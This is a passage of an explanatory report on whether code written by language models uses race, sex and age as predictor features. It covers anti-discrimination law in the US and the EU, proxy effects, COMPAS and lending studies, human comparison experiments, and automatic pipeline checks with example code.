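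Tools that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial commonly use age. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the most widely used, has nine factors, including age at arrest, but not race or sex. It adds 2 points to the score for risk of a new arrest, out of a possible 13, if the defendant is 22 or younger. A pipeline that uses age to predict reoffending therefore follows established practice, although the experiments count this as a fault.

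### Admissions

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. HR Dive (2026) notes that lawyers expected the ruling to discourage similar practices at work, although it applied only to higher education. Applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives, as long as the university judges them as individuals. A race column in an admissions predictor doesn't allow for that, because it affects applicants' predictions without regard to their experiences.

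Title VI of the Civil Rights Act extends the ban to private universities that receive federal money. According to Ogletree, four federal departments issued new rules in 2026 that narrowed their interpretation of Title VI to intentional discrimination. Using race directly in admissions is still banned.

Whether a school can consider sex in admissions depends on the type of institution. Title IX bars sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money, but its rules on admissions don't cover private undergraduate colleges, so these colleges can consider sex, for example to balance the numbers of men and women. Law schools can't, because Title IX covers admissions to graduate and professional programs that receive federal money. Most public undergraduate colleges can't either, and they are also subject to the Constitution.

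The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 prohibits age discrimination in federally funded education. Unlike the employment law, it protects people of all ages, but it permits the use of age when necessary for the normal operation of a program.

### Permission to process protected data in the EU

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act let some developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. EU data protection law requires organisations to have a specific legal ground for processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) supplied one, but only for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or set prices for life and health insurance.

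In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation, bias can arise in their work too, for example when a public authority scores permit applications.

The change has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main obligations for high-risk systems in fields such as credit and hiring won't apply until December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

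Article 4a applies only when the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it sets several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
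- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others wouldn't have worked.

Bui and colleagues overstate the Act when they say it encourages the collection of protected data. It permits this only as an exception, with strict limits. Organisations never needed that permission to process sex or age, which aren't special categories. Of the attributes in the experiment, the permission most affects race and possibly foreign birth, where that reveals ethnic origin.

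Still, the permission can expose a protected column to a code generator. A bank that holds ethnic origin for an audit might keep it in the same table as savings and loan amount. If a programmer then gives a language model the list of columns, the name `ethnic_origin` does not show that the bank may use it only to detect and correct bias. A model that keeps every predictive-looking column would probably add it to the features.

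Article 4a wouldn't permit using ethnic origin as a feature to predict loan repayment, because that is a different purpose from correcting bias. The lender would also need every new applicant's ethnic origin, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data after the bias is corrected. EU law separately prohibits racial discrimination in services that businesses offer to the public.

The article could also affect how organisations use agents. The models in Bui and colleagues' experiment received only column names and short descriptions, which reveal nothing about any particular person. But an agent that explores the data reads actual rows, and if another company runs the underlying model, sending it those rows could break the condition that no other party has access.

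### The legal status of the 20 columns

The table below shows how these US rules would apply to the seven datasets if a lender used the credit predictor to grant loans, an employer used the employment predictor to hire or promote people, an insurer used the insurance predictor to price individual health plans, and a court used the COMPAS predictor in sentencing or pretrial release.

| Dataset | Barred | Conditional | Allowed | No regulated decision |
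|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | race, sex | age (no penalty for people aged 62 or over) | | |
| Employment | sex | age (not against people aged 40 or over) | city | |
| Insurance | sex | age (3-to-1 limit), region (official rating areas) | | |
| COMPAS | race | sex (accepted in Wisconsin, unsettled elsewhere) | age | |
| Income | | | | race, sex, age |
| Law | | | | race, sex, age |
| Crime | | | | race, foreign birth |
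| Number of pairs | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

City and region aren't protected classes, although either can serve as a proxy for race. The crime data describe communities, so their race column records the racial make-up of a population rather than any individual's race. A forecast for a community doesn't by itself treat individuals differently, though a police force that acted on it would still have to respect equal protection.

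Predicting someone's income or whether they will pass the bar exam isn't a regulated decision either. An economist could lawfully include race and sex to study inequality. But if a lender used the income prediction to grant loans, or a law school used the bar exam prediction to admit students, race and sex would be unlawful inputs, and age could be used only under certain conditions.

Bui and colleagues' totals imply that between 15% and 28% of inclusions would be clearly unlawful. The models used a protected attribute about 8,830 times out of a possible 10,000, and the five barred pairs account for 2,500 of the 10,000. If the models used the attribute every time in those pairs, 2,500 inclusions would be clearly unlawful, or 28% of all inclusions. If all 1,170 omissions fell on those pairs, 1,330 inclusions would be clearly unlawful, or 15%.

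Under these assumptions, 15% to 28% of the measured inclusions would be clearly unlawful in a real US system. If a lender also used the income predictor and a law school used the bar exam predictor, nine pairs would be barred and the range would rise to 38% to 51%. Some of the conditional uses would also be unlawful, but the code alone can't show how many, because that depends on what each predictor learns and how someone uses it.

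## Whether leaving the column out makes the predictor fair

Leaving a protected attribute out of a predictor's inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness, guarantees only that two people who differ in nothing but that attribute get the same prediction. The predictor may still reject one group far more often because other inputs act as proxies for the attribute. It may also misjudge a group whose outcomes differ from those of other people with similar records. Bui and colleagues call excluding protected attributes a basic principle of algorithmic fairness, but many researchers dispute this.

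### Reasons to leave it out

A predictor that uses the column directly can treat equally qualified people differently, which is how Chen and colleagues define bias in generated code. A woman who is refused a loan because of a negative weight on sex has been judged by how other women repaid, and she cannot change that input.

Many people share this objection. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) surveyed 200 US workers, repeating their earlier survey about predicting reoffending. Race, sex and age again ranked among the least fair inputs, below juvenile offences and the current charge. The researchers point out that people choose to commit offences but don't choose their age or race. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) asked Americans about tools that judge whether a defendant is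 safe to release before trial. Among those given no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignores race and 65% preferred one that ignores gender, although each figure comes from only about 60 people.

Exclusion is also easy to audit, because anyone who can read the code can check the feature list without having the training data or choosing a measure of fair results.

There is some evidence that it leads to fairer results too. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained 512 predictors on the COMPAS data, one for every combination of nine features. Those that used only features most people considered fair had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants, though they were less accurate. Part of this result is automatic, because a predictor with no features makes the same prediction for everyone, so its error rates are equal across groups. The features that people considered fair also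 happened to reveal little about race. The researchers warn that using only such features does not guarantee fair results where those features correlate with race.

### How a proxy can preserve the gap

Suppose a bank has records on 2,000 past borrowers, half of them Black and half white. In these records, 60% of the Black borrowers and 80% of the white borrowers repaid. The city is segregated, so 90% of the Black borrowers live in the north and 90% of the white borrowers in the south. Borrowers of the same race repaid equally often in both districts.

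| Borrowers who repaid | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 |
| White | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 |
| All | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

A predictor that uses race gives every Black applicant a 60% chance of repaying and every white applicant 80%. If race is removed and district stays, the predictor gives 62% to everyone in the north and 78% to everyone in the south. The average prediction is then 63.6% for Black applicants and 76.4% for white ones. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.8, so 64% of it remains.

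The effect on loans is larger. If the bank requires a predicted chance of at least 70%, it approves all the white applicants and none of the Black ones when the predictor uses race. When the predictor leaves race out, the bank approves 90% of the white applicants and 10% of the Black ones.

The stronger the proxy, the more of the gap in average predictions remains. In this example, the remaining share is the square of the difference between the groups' chances of living in the north: (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. If 70% of Black borrowers and 30% of white borrowers lived there, only 16% of the gap would remain. Removing the column can greatly reduce the gap when proxies are weak, but a real table has many columns, and several weak proxies together may reveal race quite accurately.

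Groups' results can also differ for reasons other than a strong proxy. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the weight on a protected attribute in a simple predictor trained on biased data. When the weight was zero, the two groups still received favourable predictions at different rates.

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool helped advertisers find users who resembled their existing audience. After Facebook agreed to remove certain demographic features, the modified tool was called Special Ad Audiences. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tested both tools with source audiences skewed by gender, age, race or political views. Both tools returned audiences that reflected the skew, even though Special Ad Audiences didn't receive those features.

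The bank could remove district too, but the predictions would get worse if district also carried real information about repayment. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) proposes statistical tests to find which columns a predictor can use without adding bias. The user first names some "admissible" columns, such as the length of the loan, through which group differences may legitimately affect the result. The tests then identify other columns that either reveal nothing about the protected attribute or add no bias beyond what the admissible columns allow. They require data on the protected attribute, so a bank that had deleted race from its records couldn't run them.

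Training on race can even reduce a predictor's reliance on a proxy for it. Yale Daily News (2021) describes a method called "train then mask", which includes the protected attribute during training but gives everyone the same value for it when making predictions. In the bank example, a predictor trained on both columns would put all the weight on race and none on district, because district adds no information once race is known. If the bank then entered the same race for every applicant, all of them would get the same prediction and the gap would disappear. A generated pipeline that lists race as an ordinary feature omits the masking step and uses each applicant's actual race to make predictions.

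### Nationality in the Netherlands and race in COMPAS

Bui and colleagues cite both the Dutch benefits system and COMPAS as failures that drew researchers' attention to feature selection. The Dutch system used nationality as an input, but COMPAS didn't use race.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Officials used the model to choose which parents to check further. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the system dates from 2013 and that one of its risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Equinet, a European network of equality bodies, reports that official Dutch investigations found the same use of nationality.

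The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks or other enforcement, as NL Times reported in *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). In November 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over records of applicants' dual nationality in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (decision to impose a fine, 2021). According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the authority found that the tax office didn't need these data even for its automatic risk classification.

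Removing nationality would have ended its direct use, which is a strong argument for excluding it here, but might not have closed the gap. Other inputs may have served as proxies. The institute's figure also concerns people of foreign descent, many of whom may be Dutch citizens, and covers more of the enforcement process than the model's scores.

COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 questions, and ProPublica's *Machine Bias* states that race is not one of them. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), adds in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these questions don't enter the risk score. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts scores above "low" as higher risk:

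| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the last row, where a higher-risk rating means about the same for both groups. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also argued that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show racial bias.

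Both sides' figures can be correct because the rows are mathematically linked. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its higher-risk members who reoffend, and *t* the share of its reoffenders whom the score rates higher risk. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk is then:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

For Black defendants this is about 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, and for white defendants about 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect score can't give both groups the same *v* and the same error rates. Adding or removing race doesn't change this.

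ProPublica's data also contained an error that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). This affects the first and last rows of the table but barely changes the error rates in the middle rows.

Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. Bui and colleagues write that failures like COMPAS taught researchers to exclude protected attributes. COMPAS is a poor example of that lesson, because the racial differences arose in a score that already excluded race.

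### When a blind predictor overstates women's risk

Suppose 1,000 defendants, 800 men and 200 women, have identical criminal records, and 60% of the men (480) and 40% of the women (80) will reoffend. A predictor without sex as an input gives all of them the average risk, 56%. It overstates the women's risk by 16 percentage points and understates the men's by 4.

If a court detains everyone whose estimated risk is at least 50%, it will detain all 1,000 people using the blind predictor. Using a predictor that includes sex, it would release the 200 women, 120 of whom would not reoffend. If the cut-off is 58% instead, the court would release everyone using the blind predictor, but detain all 800 men using the one that includes sex. Including sex makes the estimates more accurate in both cases, but the cut-off determines whether the result is that women are released or that men are detained.

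Something similar happened with COMPAS in Broward County. Among defendants rated high risk, ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

For race, Nyarko and colleagues summarise a parallel argument. If police arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go, three prior arrests indicate less danger in a Black man than in a white man. A race-blind tool would treat the two records alike and overstate the Black man's risk.

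But the Broward data don't support using race to correct this. Black defendants were rearrested at higher rates than white defendants in every COMPAS risk category, so a tool trained on those arrests with race as an input would probably have raised Black defendants' scores. If uneven policing also affects who is rearrested, those higher scores would partly reflect that policing. Adding race can correct for misleading inputs only if the outcome the predictor learns from is reliable.

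*Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, argues for including race as an input. It used data on US students to predict college grades, and the predictor without race was worse at ranking Black applicants against one another. With race included, a college that wanted to admit a given number of Black students could choose those more likely to do well. The paper concludes that a college concerned about equity should change its admission cut-offs and keep the predictor as accurate as possible. The benefit of including race depends on the college wanting to admit that number of Black students, because a single cut-off for everyone could have a different effect. US colleges can no longer lawfully use race in this way after the 2023 Harvard ruling.

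Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) examined a compromise in which a predictor uses sex during training to make results more equal but doesn't receive it when making predictions. In their hiring example, such a predictor learns to favor long hair because more women than men have it. This helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women, although hair has nothing to do with the job. The researchers showed that setting a separate cut-off for each sex can balance the groups with less loss of accuracy, though US law often bars this.

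In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extended the criticism to other formal rules, including equal error rates. They argued that such rules can harm the groups they are meant to protect, and that designers should look at the consequences of decisions instead.

One reply is that people have a right to be judged as individuals, whatever the effect on their group. The woman in the example would benefit from other women's good behaviour, and each man would suffer for other men's bad behaviour. Nyarko and colleagues tested how firmly people hold this view. Some participants first read a passage explaining how a blind tool could lead to worse outcomes for Black or female defendants. On average, they no longer clearly preferred blind tools. Computer scientists and lawyers reacted much like the general public. This suggests that many people support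 exclusion because they expect it to protect disadvantaged groups. But the passage presented only the case for including the attribute, and when participants had to choose between two reasons for leaving it out, most still chose the one about treating people as individuals.

The effect of leaving the column out also depends on how people use the prediction. In a lab experiment by Gillis and co-authors (2021), participants who received predictions informed by gender made decisions with smaller average gender gaps. The paper's theoretical analysis also found that excluding group information may fail to reduce disparities, and may even increase them, if the decision-maker is biased. That result depends on specific assumptions about the data and the decision-maker.

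### Evidence from lending

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found that women paid too much for their actual risk and Black borrowers paid too little on a US online lending platform that excluded race and gender. They examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

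The platform didn't share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own predictors on the same inputs, with and without race and gender. The version without them overstated women's risk of default and understated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, which would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points but lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Including race can therefore make predictions more accurate for a disadvantaged group and leave that group worse off.

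Overall accuracy barely changed. The AUC was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. A programmer or an agent that compared only these scores would see little reason to keep the two columns and might not notice that the columns affected loans for whole groups.

The audit has some weaknesses. The platform had to infer race and gender from names and other data. The main test covers only the price of loans that the platform made, so it could miss discrimination in who got a loan. Coots and colleagues expect similar errors at other lenders, but the size and direction of those errors may differ.

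Credit scores also predict default less accurately for some groups, and adding race doesn't solve this. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) describes Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson's analysis of credit records for 50 million people. Scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth of borrowers than for richer ones. The accuracy gap hardly changed when Blattner and Nelson built scoring models tailored to minority and low-income borrowers to test some experts' claim that the ban on using race was to blame.

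The accuracy gap came mainly from thin credit files. A single missed payment is weak evidence about someone who has had only one credit card, and knowing that person's race doesn't supply the missing history. Blattner and Nelson estimated that more informative credit files could remove about half the gap.

The two lending studies are compatible because they measure different errors. A predictor can be right about a group's average risk and still be poor at telling which members will default. Adding race corrected the estimate of average risk in the platform's data, but the credit files lacked the information needed to predict which individuals would default.

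### From a risk to a measured harm

The inclusion rate counts programs that use a protected attribute in a way that needs justification, so it measures risk rather than harm. A low rate wouldn't show that the predictors were harmless, since a language model could leave out race but keep a district column that reveals it. Bui and colleagues leave such proxies for future work.

To measure harm, researchers would have to train the generated pipelines and test them on people outside the training data. They could then compare the groups' approval rates and error rates, and check whether the predicted risks matched what happened in each group. Training a second copy of each pipeline without the protected columns would show how much those columns contributed. In the bank example, removing race would narrow the gap in approvals from 100 points to 80, and the remaining 80 would be due to district.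 Researchers would also need reliable outcome data, because a predictor that reproduces biased arrest records will look accurate when they test it on more of the same records.

Training every pipeline would take a lot of computing, but a smaller test on the German credit data would be practical, since they have only 1,000 rows and a simple predictor trains on them in seconds. Repairing programs that don't run would probably take more work.

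Richter and colleagues trained pipelines that agents wrote and compared the results between groups, but the data were on skin lesions. The NeurIPS workshop benchmark measured group differences on credit and income data, but the agents had instructions to reduce unfairness. Apparently nobody has yet published a test of what happens to women or Black applicants when a language model writes a lending or hiring pipeline under a neutral prompt.

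## Who catches the column: people, instructions and automatic checks

People who build predictors by hand also tend to use protected attributes unless something prompts them not to. No published experiment appears to have given people and language models the same task, so the models' average inclusion rate of 88.3% can't be compared directly with a human rate. Two studies counted how often people chose protected columns for loan predictors, and both tested whether a warning helps.

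### How often people use protected columns

In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) asked 51 data scientists to build a predictor that would approve or refuse loans without human review. The researchers supplied synthetic data that included each applicant's race, gender, zip code and income, and didn't mention fairness when they set the task. One group worked without warnings. A second group saw warnings about protected columns and other fairness problems throughout the task, and a third saw them only near the end.

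| Warnings | Used race or gender | Used zip code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 17 people | 9 of 17 |
| Near the end | 11 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Throughout | 5 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

Without warnings, 12 of 17 participants (71%) used race or gender, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 90%. The inclusion rate counts each column separately, so the figure on that measure is between 35%, if each of the 12 used only one of the two columns, and 71%, if they all used both. Harrison and colleagues warn against generalising from such small groups.

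Some participants used the columns even though they saw a problem with them. In the group without warnings, seven people called the use of race or gender problematic. One person who saw warnings throughout kept the columns because they improved accuracy. Language models similarly used protected attributes that they could recognise when asked.

People without data science training used protected columns at least as often. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) gave 34 people ten minutes to build a loan predictor from US mortgage records by ticking boxes on a web page. Participants who saw only accuracy figures chose an average of 2.35 of the three protected columns (race, gender and ethnicity), or 78%. This is close to GPT-5 Mini's 79.3% in the pipeline experiment. However, the instructions asked for the best-performing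 predictor, which may have encouraged people to use every column.

These results give no reason to think that people are much more careful than language models. A fair comparison would require data scientists to write pipelines for the same seven datasets from the same prompts.

In *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, Biswas and Rajan (2020) tested 40 highly rated predictors that people had shared on Kaggle, a site for data and code, and found some unfairness in all of them. They didn't count how many predictors used protected columns. They also gave every predictor for a dataset the same prepared data, so the results don't show which columns the original programmers had chosen. They do describe the columns in two predictors for the income data. One used every column and the other left out only years of education, so both programmers apparently kept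 race and sex.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 engineers to predict people's maths scores from job-application details, including gender. They don't report in their summary how many engineers used gender as a feature. A general reminder about bias made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Another group received the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting unrepresentative training data. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most of the group didn't follow it, and their predictors were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

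### Specific warnings at the right moment

Warnings about particular columns had a clearer effect. In Li and Toxtli-Hernández's study, half the participants saw a caution, which they could ignore, below the list of columns whenever they selected a protected one. They chose an average of 1.12 protected columns, compared with 2.35 for the other participants. Their predictors also approved approvable applicants at more similar rates across demographic groups (a gap of 0.047, compared with 0.142). The same participants also saw a chart comparing demographic groups after training, so the effects of the caution and the chart can't be separated.

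The timing of warnings seems to matter too. In Harrison and colleagues' study, people who saw the warnings near the end could still change their work, but 11 of 17 submitted predictors that used race or gender. One participant reported not fully considering the warnings because "they only popped up at the end". By then, people had already cleaned the data and built predictors around those columns. A language model can rewrite a pipeline in seconds, so a late warning might work better for generated code, provided someone reads the warning before using the predictor.

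### Standing instructions for agents

Programmers can put instructions for a coding agent in a configuration file that it reads whenever it works on a project. They could use this file to instruct the agent to leave race, sex and age out of the features of any model that makes predictions about people, and to store them separately for audits.

Instructions of this kind seem to be very rare. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public GitHub projects. They used two language models to find statements related to ethics and checked samples by hand. Fairness came up in 5.6% of the files. None of the 93 of these that they read closely dealt with discrimination or bias. The fairness instructions covered matters such as translating a program's text or making the program usable with a screen reader.

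If the sample was representative, at most about 3% of the fairness files deal with discrimination, or some 70 files in the whole collection. This doesn't mean programmers who build lending or hiring predictors neglect the problem, because most projects on GitHub make no predictions about people. Banks and employers also tend to keep their code private, and Gao and colleagues studied only public projects.

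It is also unclear how well such an instruction would work. In the pipeline experiment, listing the forbidden columns in the request brought three of four models below 10%, but those models didn't have to find the list in a long file of unrelated rules. Gao and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether agents follow the ethical instructions in these files, and that other text the agents read can override them.

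They suggest backing up written instructions with hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. A hook could check every pipeline, whether or not the agent followed the instructions, and block any that uses a forbidden column as a feature. None of the 334 hook files in the collection dealt with fairness.

### Why searching for the word "race" fails

The simplest check would search the code for the names of protected columns. It would often be wrong, because a program can name a column without using it as a feature, or use it without naming it:

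| Code | Role of race | Search for "race" | Tracing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `X = data.drop(columns=["race", "repaid"])` | removed | false alarm | correct |
| `A = data["race"]`, used only to compare error rates | audit | false alarm | correct |
| `X = data.drop(columns=["repaid"])` | feature | missed | correct |
| `X = data[["income", "grp_2"]]`, where `grp_2` holds race | feature | missed | correct if the check recognises the column |

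The third line is probably the most serious problem for a keyword search. It removes only the outcome column and keeps all the others, so race becomes a feature even though the word "race" never appears.

A reliable check therefore has to follow the data through the program. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter) describes mlinspect, a Python library that does this by representing the pipeline as a graph of operations, such as joining tables, selecting columns and training the predictor. In the paper's example, a pipeline that predicts which patients will have serious complications, mlinspect highlights the use of race as a feature, which may be illegal, and the removal of the age-group column, which the programmer needs to compare error rates by age. A later demonstration paper, *mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha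 and colleagues, 2021), includes a "No Illegal Features" check for attributes such as gender.

The library builds its graph while the pipeline runs. A tool could check the code before it processes real records by running the pipeline on a few made-up rows with the same columns.

### The steps of a check

A check for generated pipelines could combine methods from these tools:

1. Find the protected columns. Retrograde, the software that Harrison and colleagues built, looks at column names and at sample values such as "M", "F" and "NB". The user can correct its guesses.
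2. Trace each protected column to the points where the program trains the predictor and makes predictions.
3. Classify its use as a feature, a correction during training, an audit or nothing.
4. Compare that use with the rules for the decision. This step requires someone to state what the predictor is for and where the organisation will use it.
5. Warn the user or stop the program, propose new code, and check the new code in the same way.

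If the data are available, the check can also look for proxies. Retrograde tests whether each remaining column is correlated with a protected one. The software company H2O offers a related tool, *Admissible Machine Learning*, which rates columns for relevance and safety when the data include race or gender.

There appears to be no published test of this whole sequence on pipelines written by language models.

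### A system built for fairness

*FairAgent* automates most of the work of building a predictor. The user uploads a table, and a language model suggests which columns are protected and which one to predict. The user can accept or change these suggestions. The system then prepares the data and trains an ordinary predictor for comparison. It also trains a corrected predictor, adjusting its settings until the gap between groups is close to a limit the user has set.

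Its developers tested it on the income data and law students' records, with five language models, two correction methods and two measures of fairness. One measure was the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, and the other was based on equalized odds. They set the limit at 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01, and all 40 published results were within 0.06. On the income data, accuracy ranged from about 82% to 85%.

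The system can therefore meet a numerical target on two familiar datasets. But the test results don't show how often the language model identified the right protected columns, or whether those columns remained among the features. This matters because a predictor can meet the target by treating groups differently. One of the available corrections, reject option classification, changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. For a US lender, this raises the same legal problem as separate cut-offs.

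FairAgent also doesn't help someone who asks an ordinary coding tool for a predictor without thinking about fairness. General-purpose agents aren't a reliable substitute, since they often failed to produce fair predictors even when the task required them.

### A hiring model from request to revised code

Suppose a US employer asks a coding tool to predict which applicants will get a good review after their first year. The table of past employees has columns for test score, years of experience, longest gap between jobs, age, sex and the review result. The tool writes:

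```python
data = pd.read_csv("past_hires.csv")
X = pd.get_dummies(data.drop(columns=["good_review"]))
y = data["good_review"]

X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
model = RandomForestClassifier().fit(X_train, y_train)
```

The code doesn't mention sex or age, but the second line makes both of them features. A check that traced the columns could give these warnings:

| Column | Warning |
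|---|---|
| `sex` | US employers may not use this to choose whom to hire. Remove it from the features and keep it for an audit. |
| `age` | This may not count against applicants aged 40 or over. Remove it unless someone will test the trained predictor for this. |
| `longest_gap` | Women in this table have longer gaps than men. Decide whether gaps matter for the job. |

The employer accepts the first two suggestions and leaves the third for later. The tool then revises the code:

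```python
audit_columns = ["sex", "age"]
A = data[audit_columns]
X = data.drop(columns=["good_review"] + audit_columns)
y = data["good_review"]

X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
A_test = A.loc[X_test.index]        # same people as in X_test
model = RandomForestClassifier().fit(X_train, y_train)

audit = MetricFrame(metrics=selection_rate,
                    y_true=y_test,
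                    y_pred=model.predict(X_test),
                    sensitive_features=A_test["sex"])
print(audit.by_group)
```

The predictor no longer receives sex or age. The last lines show the share of men and the share of women for whom it predicts a good review.

Suppose these shares are 30% for men and 18% for women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the four-fifths guideline. The employer removes `longest_gap` and reruns the program, and the rates change to 27% and 25%. The gap between jobs was acting as a proxy for sex, probably because more women had taken time off to care for children. The employer could measure the proxy's effect only because the program had kept the sex column for the audit. The table has no race column, so the same audit can't show how the predictor affects Black or Hispanic applicants.

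### What a check can get wrong

A check that flags every protected column will raise many false alarms. In the US settings considered earlier, the law clearly bars using the protected attribute in only five of the pipeline experiment's 20 pairs of dataset and attribute. A court tool that uses age to predict reoffending, for example, would trigger a warning every time. Users who see many warnings may stop reading them.

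Even justified warnings can be a burden. Some people found Retrograde annoying or confusing, and in early trials, showing the warnings about protected columns and proxies together overwhelmed participants. Many wanted clearer advice on what to do, but Harrison and colleagues left that decision to the user because the right response depends on the situation.

The opposite mistake is to delete the protected column altogether. This removes the warning, but also the easiest way to compare groups. A tool that rewards programs for containing no protected columns would encourage such deletions, so it should distinguish between removing a column from the features and removing it from the data.

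Proxies are harder to deal with. Retrograde's warnings greatly reduced the use of race and gender but hardly changed the use of zip code. Eight of the 17 people who got warnings throughout used zip code, compared with nine of the 17 who got none. One participant removed the length of the loan as a proxy but kept its size, which seemed too important to the decision to remove.

Many proxies also go undetected. A test of one column at a time can miss several harmless-looking columns that together reveal a protected attribute. SE-ML's guide for engineers, *Prevent Discriminatory Data Attributes Used As Model Features*, warns about this problem. The tool can't test for proxies for race if the data has no race column.

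### Who should decide

The maker of a coding tool can test how often its model selects protected columns and can build in a check. It usually can't know whether a given pipeline will set insurance prices or serve as a student exercise, so it has to choose a default. A sensible default would be to leave protected columns out of the features, keep them for an audit and tell the user. An economist who studies pay gaps could then ask for the columns back. Telling the user is important because silently removing sex from a medical predictor could make its diagnoses worse.

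The user normally knows what the predictor is for and what the columns mean, but may not know the law. The experiments with people also suggest that many users don't act on the problem unless prompted, so a tool can't assume that a user who says nothing has deliberately chosen to use race.

The organisation that will use the predictor is in the best position to set the rules. It normally bears the legal responsibility, knows where it operates, can get legal advice, and can compare results across groups once the predictor is in use. It could decide once which columns each type of decision may use, and enforce those rules with a check that runs on every pipeline. It could also store protected columns in a separate table that only auditors can open, so a coding tool has no access to them when it chooses features.

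A small business may have no lawyer or auditor, and the person who asks for the code may also be the one who uses the predictor. In that case, the tool's default may be the only safeguard.
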